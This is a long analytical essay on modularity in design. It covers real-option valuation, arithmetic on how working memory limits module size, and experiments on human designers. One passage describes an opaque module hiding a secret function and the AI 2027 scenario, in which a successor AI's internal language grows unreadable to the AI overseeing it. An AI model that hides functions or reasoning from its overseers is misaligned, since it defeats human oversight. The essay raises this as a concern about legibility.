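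A designer's working documents can therefore be modular even when the finished program isn't, so someone who finds a tangled program can't infer that its designer worked without modules. It matters more for legibility that a designer could stop using modules and the program could still run exactly as before. Its users might not notice the change until somebody asked to see how the program worked.

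The same modular design can also produce very different running programs. Parnas had built a translator for a simple language in which a program is a list of search-and-replace rules. Programmers usually divide an interpreter, which carries out the rules directly, into different modules than a compiler, which first turns them into machine code. Parnas gave separate modules to storing the rules, applying a rule, choosing the next rule and handling the text. This division worked for a compiler and for several kinds of interpreter, and many of the routines needed only slight changes.

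Makers of physical products have less freedom to remove the boundaries between modules at the end. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, follow Baldwin and Clark in distinguishing modularity in design from modularity in production and in use. Parnas's tool preserves modularity in design, but a customer can replace a part only if it is still separate when the product leaves the factory.

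### Options to reject part of a redesign

Parnas advised designers to hide difficult decisions and decisions that were likely to change, but he didn't put a value on hiding them. Baldwin and Clark did put a value on it in *Design Rules*, by treating each module as an option, a right without an obligation. A designer who tries a new version of a module can adopt it if it is better and keep the old one if it isn't.

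In a later working paper, Baldwin gives the example of a computer with four components: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Designers produce a new version of each, which has an even chance of being worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. Suppose the new drive system and screen turn out better and the other two worse. If the components are so interdependent that the designers must take all four new versions or none, the gains and losses cancel out. If the components are modules, the designers can use the two better versions, keep the old versions of the other two and gain $40. Averaged over all sixteen possible outcomes, the all-or-nothing computer gains $15 and the modular one $40.

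For the general case, Baldwin and Clark assumed that the change in value X from a redesign follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero. The redesign is then as likely to make the product worse as better. The standard deviation σ measures how far the outcomes spread. If designers can reject any result below zero, their average gain is

E[max(X, 0)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

Now divide the product into n independent modules of equal size. The variances of independent quantities add up, so if the spread for the whole product is to stay the same, each module must have a variance of σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ/√n. The average gain per module is then 0.4σ/√n, and for all n modules together it is

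n × 0.4σ/√n = 0.4σ√n.

Splitting the product into n modules therefore multiplies the expected gain by √n, before any costs. If σ is $100, the undivided product gains about $40 on average, and the same product in 25 modules gains about $200, five times as much.

Modularity also means that trying several versions of the most important part takes less work. If the quality of the attempts is normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable undivided one, counting the gains from both splitting the system and making repeated attempts.

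These gains depend on designers not knowing beforehand how a redesign will turn out. The gain in dollars is proportional to σ, so if σ is zero, there are no bad surprises to reject and splitting adds nothing. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* therefore lists uncertainty beforehand as the first condition for a process to contain such options. Gaynor and Bradner note in *Using Real Options to Value Modularity in Standards* that the √n formula doesn't depend on the variance, which is true of the ratio but not of the gain in dollars.

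A designer with perfect foresight would not need modules in the four-part computer. The designer would know that the new main board and packaging would fail, and could build a tightly integrated machine from the old versions of those two parts and the new drive system and screen, and gain the same $40.

But a large working memory would not give a designer foresight. It should reduce surprises from interactions between parts, because the designer could consider more parts at once. It wouldn't help a programmer who has to decide how to pack characters without knowing how large future indexes will be. Gaynor and Bradner give the example of email. It was clear that people would want it, but forecasters expected the X.400 standard to succeed, and the internet's standard did instead. The forecasters had trouble predicting this because users had not yet made their choice.

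### How far the option argument goes

The factor of √n is an upper estimate in one respect, because it assumes that modules succeed or fail independently. Rodrigues and Armada consider this unrealistic in *The Valuation of Modular Projects* (2005). If all the modules carry the same risk and always do well or badly together, designers will accept all of them or none, and splitting the design gains nothing unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable for some other reason.

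Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the factor. If every pair of the n modules has a correlation of r, and the spread for the whole product stays the same, the factor becomes √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)). For 25 modules, a correlation of 0.2 reduces it from 5 to about 2.1. At that correlation, adding more modules can never raise it above about 2.2.

Nobody has found a good way to measure σ, either. Analysts can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but most designs have no market price. Baldwin writes in the retrospective that practitioners kept asking where to get σ and nobody could answer them. *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) applied the theory to Parnas's indexing program, and the results agreed with his conclusions. But Rodrigues and Armada regard estimating each module's uncertainty as the main difficulty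 in this approach, so the agreement is better evidence that the two theories are compatible than that the numbers are right.

The argument also requires that designers can leave out a part that fails. Baldwin's working paper contrasts the computer with a factory process in which every step is essential and the slowest one limits the output. More variation in any step tends to lower the output, so managers do better to remove the variation than to experiment. They can still separate the steps with buffers, such as stocks of half-finished goods, though this makes the process somewhat less efficient. In a draft chapter of *Design rules, volume 2*, Baldwin shows that the best number of modules and buffers rises as technology changes faster.

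Gaynor and Bradner count the costs of creating modules, testing each new version, and testing how it works with the rest of the system. Dividing a system too finely can also stop it from improving. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* describes a simulation in which overly small modules led to cycles of change without progress, presumably because improving one module repeatedly made others that depended on it work worse. Dividing the system too little did less harm, but designers considered fewer designs and settled too early on inferior ones.

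A simple version of the calculation shows how these costs limit the number of modules. If each module adds a fixed cost c, the net gain from n modules is about 0.4σ√n − cn, which is largest when

n = (0.2σ / c)².

With σ at $100 and c at $4, the best number is 25. Halving the uncertainty reduces it to about six, and halving the cost per module raises it to 100.

More working memory would lower σ to the extent that surprises come from interactions the designer failed to consider, but it could also lower c. Gamba and Fusari point out that designers must know all the dependencies in a system before they can write the rules for splitting it, and that a system may seem interconnected only because its designer knows too little about it. A designer who can trace more dependencies should more easily see where to draw boundaries. If the fall in c outweighs the fall in σ, a designer with a larger memory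 would do best to use more modules.

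## What theory predicts for a designer with a larger working memory

If a better memory makes good boundaries easier to find, a more capable designer could end up with more modules than a human would. Vernor Vinge imagined the opposite in his 1992 science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Its plantlike aliens ride on wheeled carts called skrodes, which also serve as their short-term memory. From outside, a skrode is an ordinary machine that a very simple factory could build, but its electronics are "a seemingly random mass of components", with no hierarchy or modules. The electronics work far more efficiently than anything minds of human ability could design, but nobody can hope to repair or debug them.

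### The exchange of 1998

Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted this passage in *SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), on a mailing list about future technology. He was defending his guess that the software of minds far beyond ours would contain no duplicated calculations and no modules if those minds wanted maximum efficiency.

Anders Sandberg, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, had objected that efficiency has to include robustness. A mind spread across the solar system would be in trouble if its only copy of some skill were at the other end. He added that large systems tend to grow out of older ones, that a system without modules is very hard to change, and that there are no monoliths in nature.

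Yudkowsky answered that there are no web browsers in nature either. He agreed that non-modular design makes change hard for people and for evolution, but he blamed this on dependencies too complex for a human mind to follow. In his view, evolution can refine details indefinitely but can't perceive overall patterns, while people can plan an architecture but struggle to write a few lines of code. He saw each way of designing as the result of a limitation and thought the ideal solution would have no pattern at all.

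Sandberg asked what such a design would be ideal for. He thought it might be good for compressing data, but not for maintaining or extending a system, because redesigning everything from scratch whenever something changed would be uneconomical. He also argued that any mind can manage only a limited number of dependencies, and that in a highly interconnected system the number of dependencies grows much faster than the number of parts. Even posthumans would therefore probably have trouble with unstructured code.

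Yudkowsky thought that Sandberg was confusing the faults of human design with the faults of intelligent design in general. He told Eugene Leitl, another participant, that people's designs are fragile because people are slow, have little attention and can attend to only one thing at a time, and that advanced AIs would not have these problems. In *Singularity Analysis*, an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a "codic cortex" that would let it perceive machine-level code as directly as our visual cortex lets us perceive objects. Such an AI would not need a programming language. He expected even the first AIs that could program to be about as incomprehensible to us as a skrode.

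Robustness is a weak argument for modules, because a designer can copy a whole monolithic system and keep the spare somewhere else. Yudkowsky also pointed out that identical copies can all fail in the same way, and he preferred using several different algorithms for the same job. We can't learn much from nature about a designer that handles tangled systems easily, since both men agreed that evolution has trouble with them.

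But Yudkowsky's vision had more modules in it than he admitted. He remarked that there would be no year 2000 problem if a single module handled every date in the world. Leitl replied that a bug in that module would then drive everyone who relied on it extinct. Both points are fair, but Yudkowsky's is nearly the same as Parnas's rule about hiding decisions. To remove every duplicated calculation, a designer has to put each one in a single place and let the rest of the system call it. A routine that many others call through a fixed interface is a module in most respects.

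### A thousand times the capacity

Sandberg's claim about dependencies is the part of the exchange most relevant to memory, and simple arithmetic can test it. The numbers here are illustrative, and neither man worked them out.

Suppose a designer can manage at most four parts when each may affect all the others. A group of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four parts make 6 pairs. A designer with 1,000 times the capacity can manage 6,000 pairs, which allows a group of at most 110 parts, with 5,995 pairs. A thousandfold increase in capacity therefore increases the size of the group less than thirtyfold.

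Counting only pairs of parts may understate how much a designer has to consider. Any two of a kettle, a heater and a toaster can run safely on the same circuit, yet all three together can blow the fuse. A designer who has to consider every combination of n parts faces 2ⁿ subsets, which is 16 for four parts. With a thousand times the memory, the designer could handle 16,000 subsets, roughly the number for 14 parts (16,384). That is only ten more parts, because each added part doubles the number of subsets and ten doublings is about a thousandfold increase.

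But most parts of real systems don't affect every other part. If each part affects only three others, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of parts, and 6,000 links are enough for 4,000 parts. As Sandberg himself says, the explosion happens only in highly interconnected systems.

A system of a million parts is too large for a single group in any of these cases, so the designer must combine groups into larger groups. If each group has at most k members, a hierarchy with L levels can contain up to kᴸ parts. With four members per group, ten levels are enough for a million parts, because 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. The table gives the results for the larger memory, and its last column shows how much capacity the designer would need, relative to the small memory, to do without modules.

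| Designer, and what it must track | Largest group | Levels for a million parts | Levels for a billion parts | Capacity needed to treat a million parts as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small memory | 4 | 10 | 15 | See the rows below |
| 1,000 times the memory, every subset | 14 | 6 | 8 | A multiple with about 301,000 digits |
| 1,000 times the memory, every pair | 110 | 3 | 5 | 83 billion times |
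| 1,000 times the memory, three links per part | 4,000 | 2 | 3 | 250,000 times |

(The 6 in the second row is a little generous, since five levels of 14 would already hold more than half a million parts.)

More memory therefore makes modules larger and fewer, and hierarchies shallower, but it eliminates neither. A million parts need about 333,000 groups, counting all levels, if each group has four members, about 77,000 if each has 14, and about 9,200 if each has 110. Nick Bostrom, summing up the debate on the same mailing list, described Sandberg as tending to expect trade-offs and diminishing returns. By this arithmetic, returns do diminish strongly, at least when the parts are densely connected.

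It doesn't show that every mind must have modules. If the work grows with the number of subsets of parts, no physically possible memory could treat a million parts as one group. If it grows with the number of pairs, about 36 doublings of capacity would be enough, or about 18 if only linked pairs count and each part has three links. A sufficiently large mind could then design something the size of a present-day program with no internal boundaries. Sandberg's limit would still apply to any larger systems that mind wanted to build. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this when he pictured software frontiers where a superintelligence understands its latest systems well enough to design them but not well enough to remove the old code.

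Programmers have since restated both positions with language models in mind. Dimitri Glazkov's blog post *AI Baklava* (2024) calls layers of abstraction an artifact of the limits of human minds, and suggests that an engineer with a nearly infinite capacity could write good code with few layers or none. Glazkov guessed that a language model's capacity is roughly proportional to its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. If so, models with larger windows should need fewer layers. This agrees with the table, but if the code is densely connected, removing every layer would take far more than a thousandfold increase in capacity. A model also may not be able to relate everything that fits in its window, and experimenters have measured this ability.

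Mark Seemann, who wrote a book on keeping code small enough for human short-term memory, notes in *AI-friendly code?* (2026) that a growing code base can also overflow a language model's context window. The two limits didn't seem very different to him. On this view, a language model needs modules for the same reason a person does, though its modules might be a different size.

### When the modules outgrow the reader

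A module that suits a larger mind may be too big for a human one. A person who can consider six pairs of parts at a time would need about a thousand sittings to go through the group of 110 parts that all affect one another, and would then have to relate what they learned in each sitting to the rest. Dividing the group into smaller ones afterwards hardly helps. With 27 groups of four and one of two, only 163 of the 5,995 pairs fall inside a group, and the other 97 per cent run between groups.

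A person can't take in even an overview of the three-level design, because its top level consists of around a hundred large modules that may all affect one another.

Such a system could still score high for modularity if the score is the share of strong links that fall inside modules. People could also still test and replace its modules through their interfaces. So a system can become much less legible while remaining modular. A study of whether people will be able to follow an AI's designs would therefore need to measure how big and how densely connected the modules are, as well as how cleanly they divide.

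However, the calculation treats all the parts as different. A large module could still be easy to understand if its parts follow a regular pattern. A chessboard has 64 squares, for example, but you can describe it in one sentence because the pattern repeats.

An illegible module can also hide a secret function. In Vinge's novel, the skrodes have one that a hostile superintelligence put there. Yudkowsky considered this a plot flaw, because the novel's other superintelligences, the Powers, would have noticed. A Power normally understands every program of that size completely, so a single part it couldn't understand would make it suspicious. The trick could work only on a Power that accepted opaque parts as normal because analysing them took too much computing. People who routinely use machine-designed products they can't understand would likewise accept one more opaque part without worrying.

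People could ask another AI to read the module for them, if it had enough capacity and they trusted it. AI 2027, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how this could go wrong. A model called Agent-3 is assigned to oversee its successor, Agent-4, but Agent-4's internal language becomes as alien to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. The passage is about the AIs' own thinking, but the same difficulty would arise with the things they design, because a system is legible only to readers with enough capacity.

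### Modular on the drawing board, merged in the product

Vinge's character had only the finished cart to go by, and the novel calls the diagrams he looked at "dissections really". The makers of the skrodes may have had a perfectly modular design on file, because a runnable representation can lose the module boundaries its designer drew, as in Parnas's indexing program. An AI with a large memory could likewise design in modules and deliver a merged product. People could then follow the design from the working files, unless the AI or its owner threw them away or kept them secret.

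24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk coding was a top job for decades* (2026) reports Elon Musk's prediction that people might stop bothering with code by the end of 2026 because AI would create the binary, the machine-level program, directly. He called code "an intermediate step" that nobody would need. His prediction is close to Yudkowsky's codic cortex. NDTV's *Elon Musk predicts coding will be obsolete* reports that he also expected a gain in efficiency.

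A reply to Musk, *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, points out that compilers already turn source code into binaries in milliseconds. Programmers have tested compilers for decades, and some, such as CompCert, come with mathematical proofs of correctness, whereas language models make things up. The reply also quotes Glauber Costa, founder of the software company Turso, who thinks the real question is whether it is economical for an AI to write binaries, since everything an AI does uses tokens (the units of text it processes).

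Costa's objection should hold for longer than the one about reliability. Models can become more accurate and can check their work with proofs, but it will still be wasteful for them to reason at length about something that a simple tool does well with far less computation. Yudkowsky made nearly the same point in 1998. He asked why anyone would spend a million generations evolving code that only needs to run once, and suggested that a designer should not use more computing power to optimise a program than the program would use unoptimised.

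If that is right, even a brilliant designer has reason to leave most software in ordinary modules, because merging them by hand would save too little. The savings could be worth the effort for a routine that runs billions of times a day. Yudkowsky guessed that programs written this way might concentrate on the innermost loops, the instructions a computer repeats most often. Tangled designs would then appear first in small, heavily used pieces of larger systems that stayed modular.

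### Reasons to keep modules small

A designer could also keep its modules small enough for people even though it had no need to, possibly because the subject itself has parts. Leitl defended object-oriented programming, which builds programs from units that each combine some data with the functions that use it, on the ground that the physical world also consists of independent objects that interact. Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than a fad, but thought it came from the structure of human thought. Simon's building gives Leitl some support. Heat moves more slowly between rooms than within them, so a program that simulates the building has a natural boundary at every wall, whoever writes it. The argument is weaker for something like a tax return, where the divisions are largely human inventions.

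From the 1920s, the psychologist Alexander Luria studied S., a man with an apparently limitless memory. S. could memorise 70 items, where most people manage about seven, and could repeat them sixteen years later. In *The 0x programmer*, the programmer and psychologist Adam Tornhill (2022) imagines what kind of programmer S. would have been. At first he thinks S. could ignore good design. S. could write functions thousands of lines long and change business rules all over the program with little risk, because he would remember where everything was.

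Tornhill then argues that S. would have struggled, because he remembered things as vivid images and had great difficulty with abstract ideas. He would have treated every small variation as a new problem, and he could not have written a library for other programs to use. But S.'s memory was unusual in kind as well as in size, and recalling 70 items is not the same as relating them, so his case doesn't show that a large memory harms a designer. Tornhill's point about libraries is more useful, because a designer that repeatedly solves similar problems saves work by separating out what those problems have in common, however much it remembers. The resulting modules need only be general, though, and some could be far too large for a person to follow.

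Eric Drexler has predicted that AI systems will be modular. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he expected AI to develop as a wide range of services, including services that develop new ones, rather than as a single opaque agent that improves itself. This resembles a division of labour more than a response to limited cognition. Boundaries between services would let people see what each one does, but not necessarily how it works. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further and forecasts that knowledge will move out of "opaque parameter blobs" into explicit representations that are easy to update, which would help human readers a great deal. However, his argument is mainly about what AI will make possible and affordable, and a developer in a hurry may not ask for explicit representations.

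The strongest pressure for small modules may come from the needs of whoever maintains the system. Glazkov expected that language models would stay "abysmally bad" at understanding large code bases, and that engineers would respond by making the layers of their software thinner, so that models had narrow, safe areas to work in. Coding agents have improved greatly since 2024, but cost still gives companies a reason to use small, cheap models for routine work and large ones only where necessary. A module then has to be simple enough for the least capable model or person maintaining it to change safely. In the version of the arithmetic that counts pairs, a designer that can manage 110 densely connected parts should limit a module to 35 if a model with a tenth of its capacity will repair it, and to four if a person will.

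## Studies of human designers and the things they make

The figure of four densely connected parts for a person is close to what psychologists have measured. *The Magical Mystery Four* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*) estimates that the central store of a young adult's working memory holds three to five meaningful items. But designers also have to relate the items, which may be harder than storing them. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) investigates how many variables a person can relate at once.

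This is difficult to measure because people break large problems into chunks without noticing. A baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step. The researchers therefore used statistical interactions, which are hard to chunk. For example, fertiliser may help a plant more when it is well watered, which is a two-way interaction. If the size of that extra benefit also depends on the soil, the interaction is three-way, and nobody can work it out by studying the variables two at a time.

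*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release, describes a study in which thirty academics who were used to such data completed sentences describing graphs of interactions between made-up variables. Each problem had between two and five variables. The academics were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most people can keep track of.

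The participants had graphs to look at and knew how to read them, so they probably had trouble relating the variables, not remembering data or understanding the format. The University of Queensland (2005) warned in an announcement that overloaded workers may simplify a task by leaving out parts of it, and so make the wrong decision. Designers run the same risk when they ignore interactions they can't follow. A module boundary makes ignoring them safer because it weakens the interactions.

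The experiment supports the premise of the bounded-cognition explanation, that people can't reason about many interactions at once, but it doesn't show that this limit is why artifacts have modules. Nobody in the study designed anything, and the researchers deliberately prevented the chunking that engineers rely on.

### Sliders and gauges

Frey and Hirschi (2002), in *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, set people a task closer to engineering. Twelve paid participants had to move sliders on a screen until every gauge was inside a target range covering 5 per cent of its scale. Each task had two to five sliders and the same number of gauges. The gauges changed only when the participant pressed a button, because designers usually learn the effect of a change only after running a test. Participants couldn't use pen, paper or a calculator.

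Each slider moved one gauge in the uncoupled tasks and all of the gauges in the coupled tasks. In one coupled task with three sliders, raising the first slider by one unit raised the gauges by 0.683, 0.658 and 0.317. Raising the second slider lowered the first gauge by 0.658 and raised the other two by 0.366 and 0.658.

With two sliders, coupling raised the average time only from 24 seconds to 40. The time for uncoupled tasks grew linearly with the number of sliders, because people set them one after another. The time for coupled tasks multiplied by about 3.4 with each added slider. Frey and Hirschi had tried tasks with six sliders in a pilot study, but many people became frustrated and refused to finish.

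People also changed their approach when coupled tasks had more than two variables. With two, they worked out what each slider did and then moved fairly directly to the target. With three or more, they seemed to wander, and in a typical case almost half the moves led away from the target. Some participants treated the system as if it had modules, although it had none. They concentrated on two sliders and two gauges while the other gauges were far off target, then made a large change elsewhere and started again.

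Memory limits could explain why the change came where it did. Two sliders and two gauges involve four numbers, one for the effect of each slider on each gauge. Three of each involve nine, and five of each involve 25. However, the 3.4ⁿ rule also fits the two-variable tasks, which people solved in a different way. Frey and Hirschi suspected that this fit was a coincidence.

A computer can solve the same problems as a set of linear equations. The standard method takes

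(2/3)n³ + (5/2)n² − (7/6)n

arithmetic operations, which is 13 for two variables and 140 for five. The table compares this growth with the growth in human time, counting the two-variable task as 1 in every column. It includes a repetition of the experiment by Grogan and de Weck (2016), in *Collaboration and complexity*, with 30 volunteers. The human figures come from the formulas that the researchers fitted to their data.

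| Variables | People, coupled (Frey and Hirschi) | People, coupled (Grogan and de Weck) | People, uncoupled (Grogan and de Weck) | Computer, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 39.3 | 23.1 (extrapolated) | 2.2 | 10.8 |

At three variables, the people slowed down only slightly more than the computer did, but after that the gap widened quickly. If the 3.4ⁿ rule held for ten variables, a person would need more than eight days without a break. A computer would need 905 operations, which take it a tiny fraction of a second. (Nobody has tested people on ten variables, and given what happened with six, it would be hard to find volunteers.)

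The comparison is a little unfair, since the computer starts with the numbers that describe the system and the participants had to discover them. But that takes few tests, because moving one slider shows its effect on every gauge, and in a linear system these effects add up. After five tests, a designer who kept perfect records would know all 25 numbers of a five-variable system and could calculate the answer, then confirm it with a sixth test. Coupling would give that designer more arithmetic but no more tests. So most of the extra time people took must have come from the limits of their memory and mental arithmetic.

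This is good evidence that limited working memory makes coupling hard to handle, but it depends on the system being linear. A perfect memory would hardly help someone open Simon's safe if its dials were coupled, and real design problems fall somewhere between the sliders and the safe.

Frey and Hirschi disagreed with axiomatic design, a theory developed by the engineer Nam Suh. It treats the independence of a product's functions as a self-evident principle, and one of its theorems implies that nobody can manufacture a coupled product. Frey and Hirschi thought that designers need to avoid coupling because of "human cognitive limitations", and that a coupled design with only two functions may be worth having if it is cheaper or simpler. Their view is close to the strong form of the bounded-cognition explanation, but it goes beyond what their experiment showed. They urged great care in applying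 the results to real design, where people have experience and software to help them. With just a pencil, the participants could have written down the 25 numbers.

Grogan and de Weck found that each added coupled variable multiplied the time by 2.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.56 to 3.18), and each uncoupled one by 1.31. The original figure for coupled variables was 3.4, and they thought the difference might be due to their interface, which updated the gauges without a button press.

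They also divided some tasks among two or three people, who could talk but not see one another's screens. By their formula, two people took about 2.7 times as long on a coupled task as one person would have alone, and three people took about 4.9 times as long, using nearly 15 times as many person-hours. Even on uncoupled tasks, three people took about 2.7 times as long as one, because one person might control a slider while somebody else watched its gauge. Dividing a product into independent parts doesn't save much time if the work on each part is split among several people.

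Adding people slowed the work by about the same proportion however many variables the task had. This suggests that communication itself slows work, and would do so even for AI agents with perfect memories. The delay was unusually long in this experiment because the researchers deliberately restricted communication and gave people work that was better done alone. The experiment supports the divided-labour explanation, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in an engineering firm.

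Both experiments also used tasks in which everything affected everything else, which is rare in practice. Grogan and de Weck cite a 2014 study by Sinha in which people assembled molecular models. The effort required rose with the 1.48th power of structural complexity, so doubling the complexity multiplied the effort by about 2.8. This growth is much slower than a tripling with each added variable.

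### Cities and overlapping groups

Unlike Frey and Hirschi's participants, planners of new cities can choose how their systems are arranged. In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander argued that planned cities reflect the limits of their planners' minds. He compared cities that had grown over many years, such as Siena, Liverpool and Kyoto, with planned ones, such as Brasília, Chandigarh and the British New Towns.

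Christopher Alexander described a city by its units, the groups of physical things that work together. In one of his examples, a newspaper rack stood outside a drugstore in Berkeley, near a traffic light. People waiting for the light to change read the headlines, and some bought a paper, so the rack, the light and the pavement between them formed a unit. The drugstore, its entrance and the rack formed another unit, which overlapped the first because both included the rack.

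Alexander defined two ways of arranging such units, each by an axiom:

- A collection of sets is a tree if, for any two sets in it, either one lies wholly inside the other or they have nothing in common.
- A collection of sets is a semilattice if, whenever two sets in it overlap, the part they share also belongs to the collection.

Every tree is also a semilattice, because it has no partial overlaps that could break the second rule. But a semilattice can contain far more sets. With 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 sets of two or more elements. If we start with 20 separate elements and join two groups at a time, each join creates one new set and leaves one group fewer, so after 19 joins everything is in a single set. A semilattice can contain every possible set. Each element is either in a set or out of it, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets, and 1,048,555 of them have at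 least two elements.

A tree is a strict modular hierarchy. In Alexander's words, no piece of a unit connects to other units except "through the medium of that unit as a whole". He compared this to a family whose members could make friends outside it only if the whole family made the friendship.

Alexander found tree structures in nine well-known city plans. The 1943 plan for Greater London, for example, divided the city into separate communities and each community into smaller units with their own shops and schools. But Londoners often worked in a different community from the one they lived in. The planner Ruth Glass proposed 29 neighbourhoods for Middlesbrough. When she checked them against the areas served by schools, clubs and post offices, she found that those areas overlapped and did not match the neighbourhoods.

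According to Alexander, planners draw trees because nobody can picture overlapping groups all at once. His example is an orange, a watermelon, an American football and a tennis ball. You can group them as two fruits and two balls, or as two small round things and two large egg-shaped things. You can switch quickly between the two groupings, but he claimed you cannot picture all four groups at once. He also cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who showed people a pattern for a quarter of a second and asked them to draw it. Many drew overlapping shapes as separate ones.

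The mathematician Frank Harary and the architect J. Rockey accepted Alexander's psychology but not the rest of his argument. In *A city is not a semilattice either* (1976), they complained that he never settled what his units were. They were traffic lights and newspaper racks in one example, clusters of houses in another, and whole neighbourhoods in a third. More seriously, he judged the planned cities by their layout on paper but judged Cambridge, his example of a natural city, partly by activities such as drinking coffee. A city whose plan looks like a tree may still have plenty of overlapping activity. Harary and Rockey were surprised that he had not compared the plan of a new city with that of an old one.

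They also showed that an ordinary street grid, like Manhattan's, isn't a semilattice. Their definition uses points and arrows instead of sets, and requires any two points to have a single closest point from which a traveller can reach both. In a grid, two crossings can be equally good starting points, with neither leading to the other. The pedestrian routes in Johann Valentin Andreae's plan for Christianopolis, an ideal city of 1619 with a rigid symmetrical layout, do form a semilattice. So people can design something that isn't a tree, even when they are trying to be tidy.

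Alexander's contrast is weak evidence about the effect of limited memory, even without the problem of inconsistent units. The people who built Siena had the same kind of brain as the planners of Brasília, but they worked differently. Siena's many builders made small changes over centuries, each responding to what was already there, while Brasília's few planners had to imagine a whole city at once. Planners also had practical reasons for some boundaries, and Alexander acknowledged that early attempts to separate housing from work were a response to dirty factories. He plausibly explains how a mental limit could produce modules, but doesn't establish that it did.

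### Teams and the programs they write

In 1968, the computer scientist Melvin Conway proposed that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. This is now known as Conway's law, or among management scholars as the mirroring hypothesis. Somebody has to discuss each link between two parts of a product, so teams that rarely talk should build parts with few links, while people who share a room can add links easily.

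When a team's structure matches its product's, either could have shaped the other. Researchers studying the design of a jet engine found that engineers tended to communicate with each other when their parts met. But managers may have arranged the communication to suit the engine. To separate the two possibilities, researchers need to compare products that do the same job but come from very different organisations.

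MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, found such pairs in software. Each pair consisted of an open-source project, whose many volunteers were usually scattered across dozens of countries and organisations, and a program written by a small, dedicated team, usually at a single site. The open-source accounting program GnuCash, for example, had 138 contributors in 27 countries.

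To measure modularity, they used a tool that records which source files call functions in other files. If file A calls file B, a change to B may force a change to A, and then to any file that calls A. The propagation cost is the share of a program's files that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect, directly or through such a chain.

The arrangement of the calls can matter more than their number. Suppose six files have five calls between them. If the calls form a chain, with A calling B, B calling C and so on to F, the propagation cost is 58 per cent (21 of the 36 possible pairs, counting each file as affecting itself). If A, B, C, D and E each call F instead, it is 31 per cent (11 of the 36).

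| Type of program | Loosely organised | Propagation cost | Tightly organised | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, larger version | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux, smaller version | 7.2% | XNU (Apple) | 24.8% |
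| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The loosely organised side was more modular for all five types of program. If organisation made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. The gap within a pair ranges from about twofold to sixfold. (The abstract's "factor of eight" seems to compare programs from different pairs.) A change to one file of Solaris could affect more than 2,400 others.

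The spreadsheets are an exception. Gnumeric was open source, but its propagation cost was two to three times that of most of the other open-source programs. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40 per cent of its changes and four people about 70 per cent. In the Apache web server, where the busiest contributor made less than 7 per cent of the changes, the propagation cost was under 1 per cent. Gnumeric was therefore organised more like a small firm, which could explain why its code looked more like a firm's. But the tangled code may also have put volunteers off, as the number of people contributing to Gnumeric fell from more than 50 in a year to between 10 and 15.

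MacCormack and colleagues couldn't assign organisations to programs at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. They matched the pairs by size and purpose but did not check that the programs had the same features. Many of the open-source projects also began later, when people knew more about how to build such products. Linux and Solaris, though, were developed at about the same time, and both drew on the older Unix system. The sample also includes only large, successful open-source projects. Volunteers may have ignored tangled programs, so that only the modular ones grew large. If so, the volunteers didn't necessarily make the code modular.

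Even with those doubts, the study is a problem for the idea that memory alone determines modularity. Programmers at Sun and Apple wrote far less modular programs than the volunteers who wrote Linux, and there's no reason to think their working memories were much larger. Something else must account for the difference, and organisation is the obvious candidate. Memory may still be important, but the study couldn't show its effect because all the programmers had the same human limits on memory.

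The way developers are organised may affect how modular their designs are partly because human memory is limited. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that open-source leaders may choose modular designs because volunteers can't contribute to a program without understanding enough of it. A volunteer with a much larger memory might be able to contribute to a tangled program. MacCormack and colleagues also suggest that people who never meet make fewer connections between their parts of a program, while people who share an office exchange information and use it to improve performance. This second explanation depends less on memory.

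The tightly organised teams also show that human limits don't force people to build very modular programs. Small groups wrote and sold software in which a change to one file could affect nearly half the others. Perhaps they didn't know how tangled it was. The managers the researchers worked with almost always believed that their designs were highly modular, but the boxes they drew on whiteboards rarely matched the links in the code. An inaccurate diagram arguably makes software harder to understand than no diagram, because someone who trusts it will overlook the chains of dependencies between the boxes.

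*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies and found that mirroring was common but not universal across industries and firms. It described mirroring as a way of solving technical problems that "conserves scarce cognitive resources", because people need to keep in close contact only with colleagues whose work affects theirs. On this account, Conway's law is another case in which divided labour and bounded cognition overlap.

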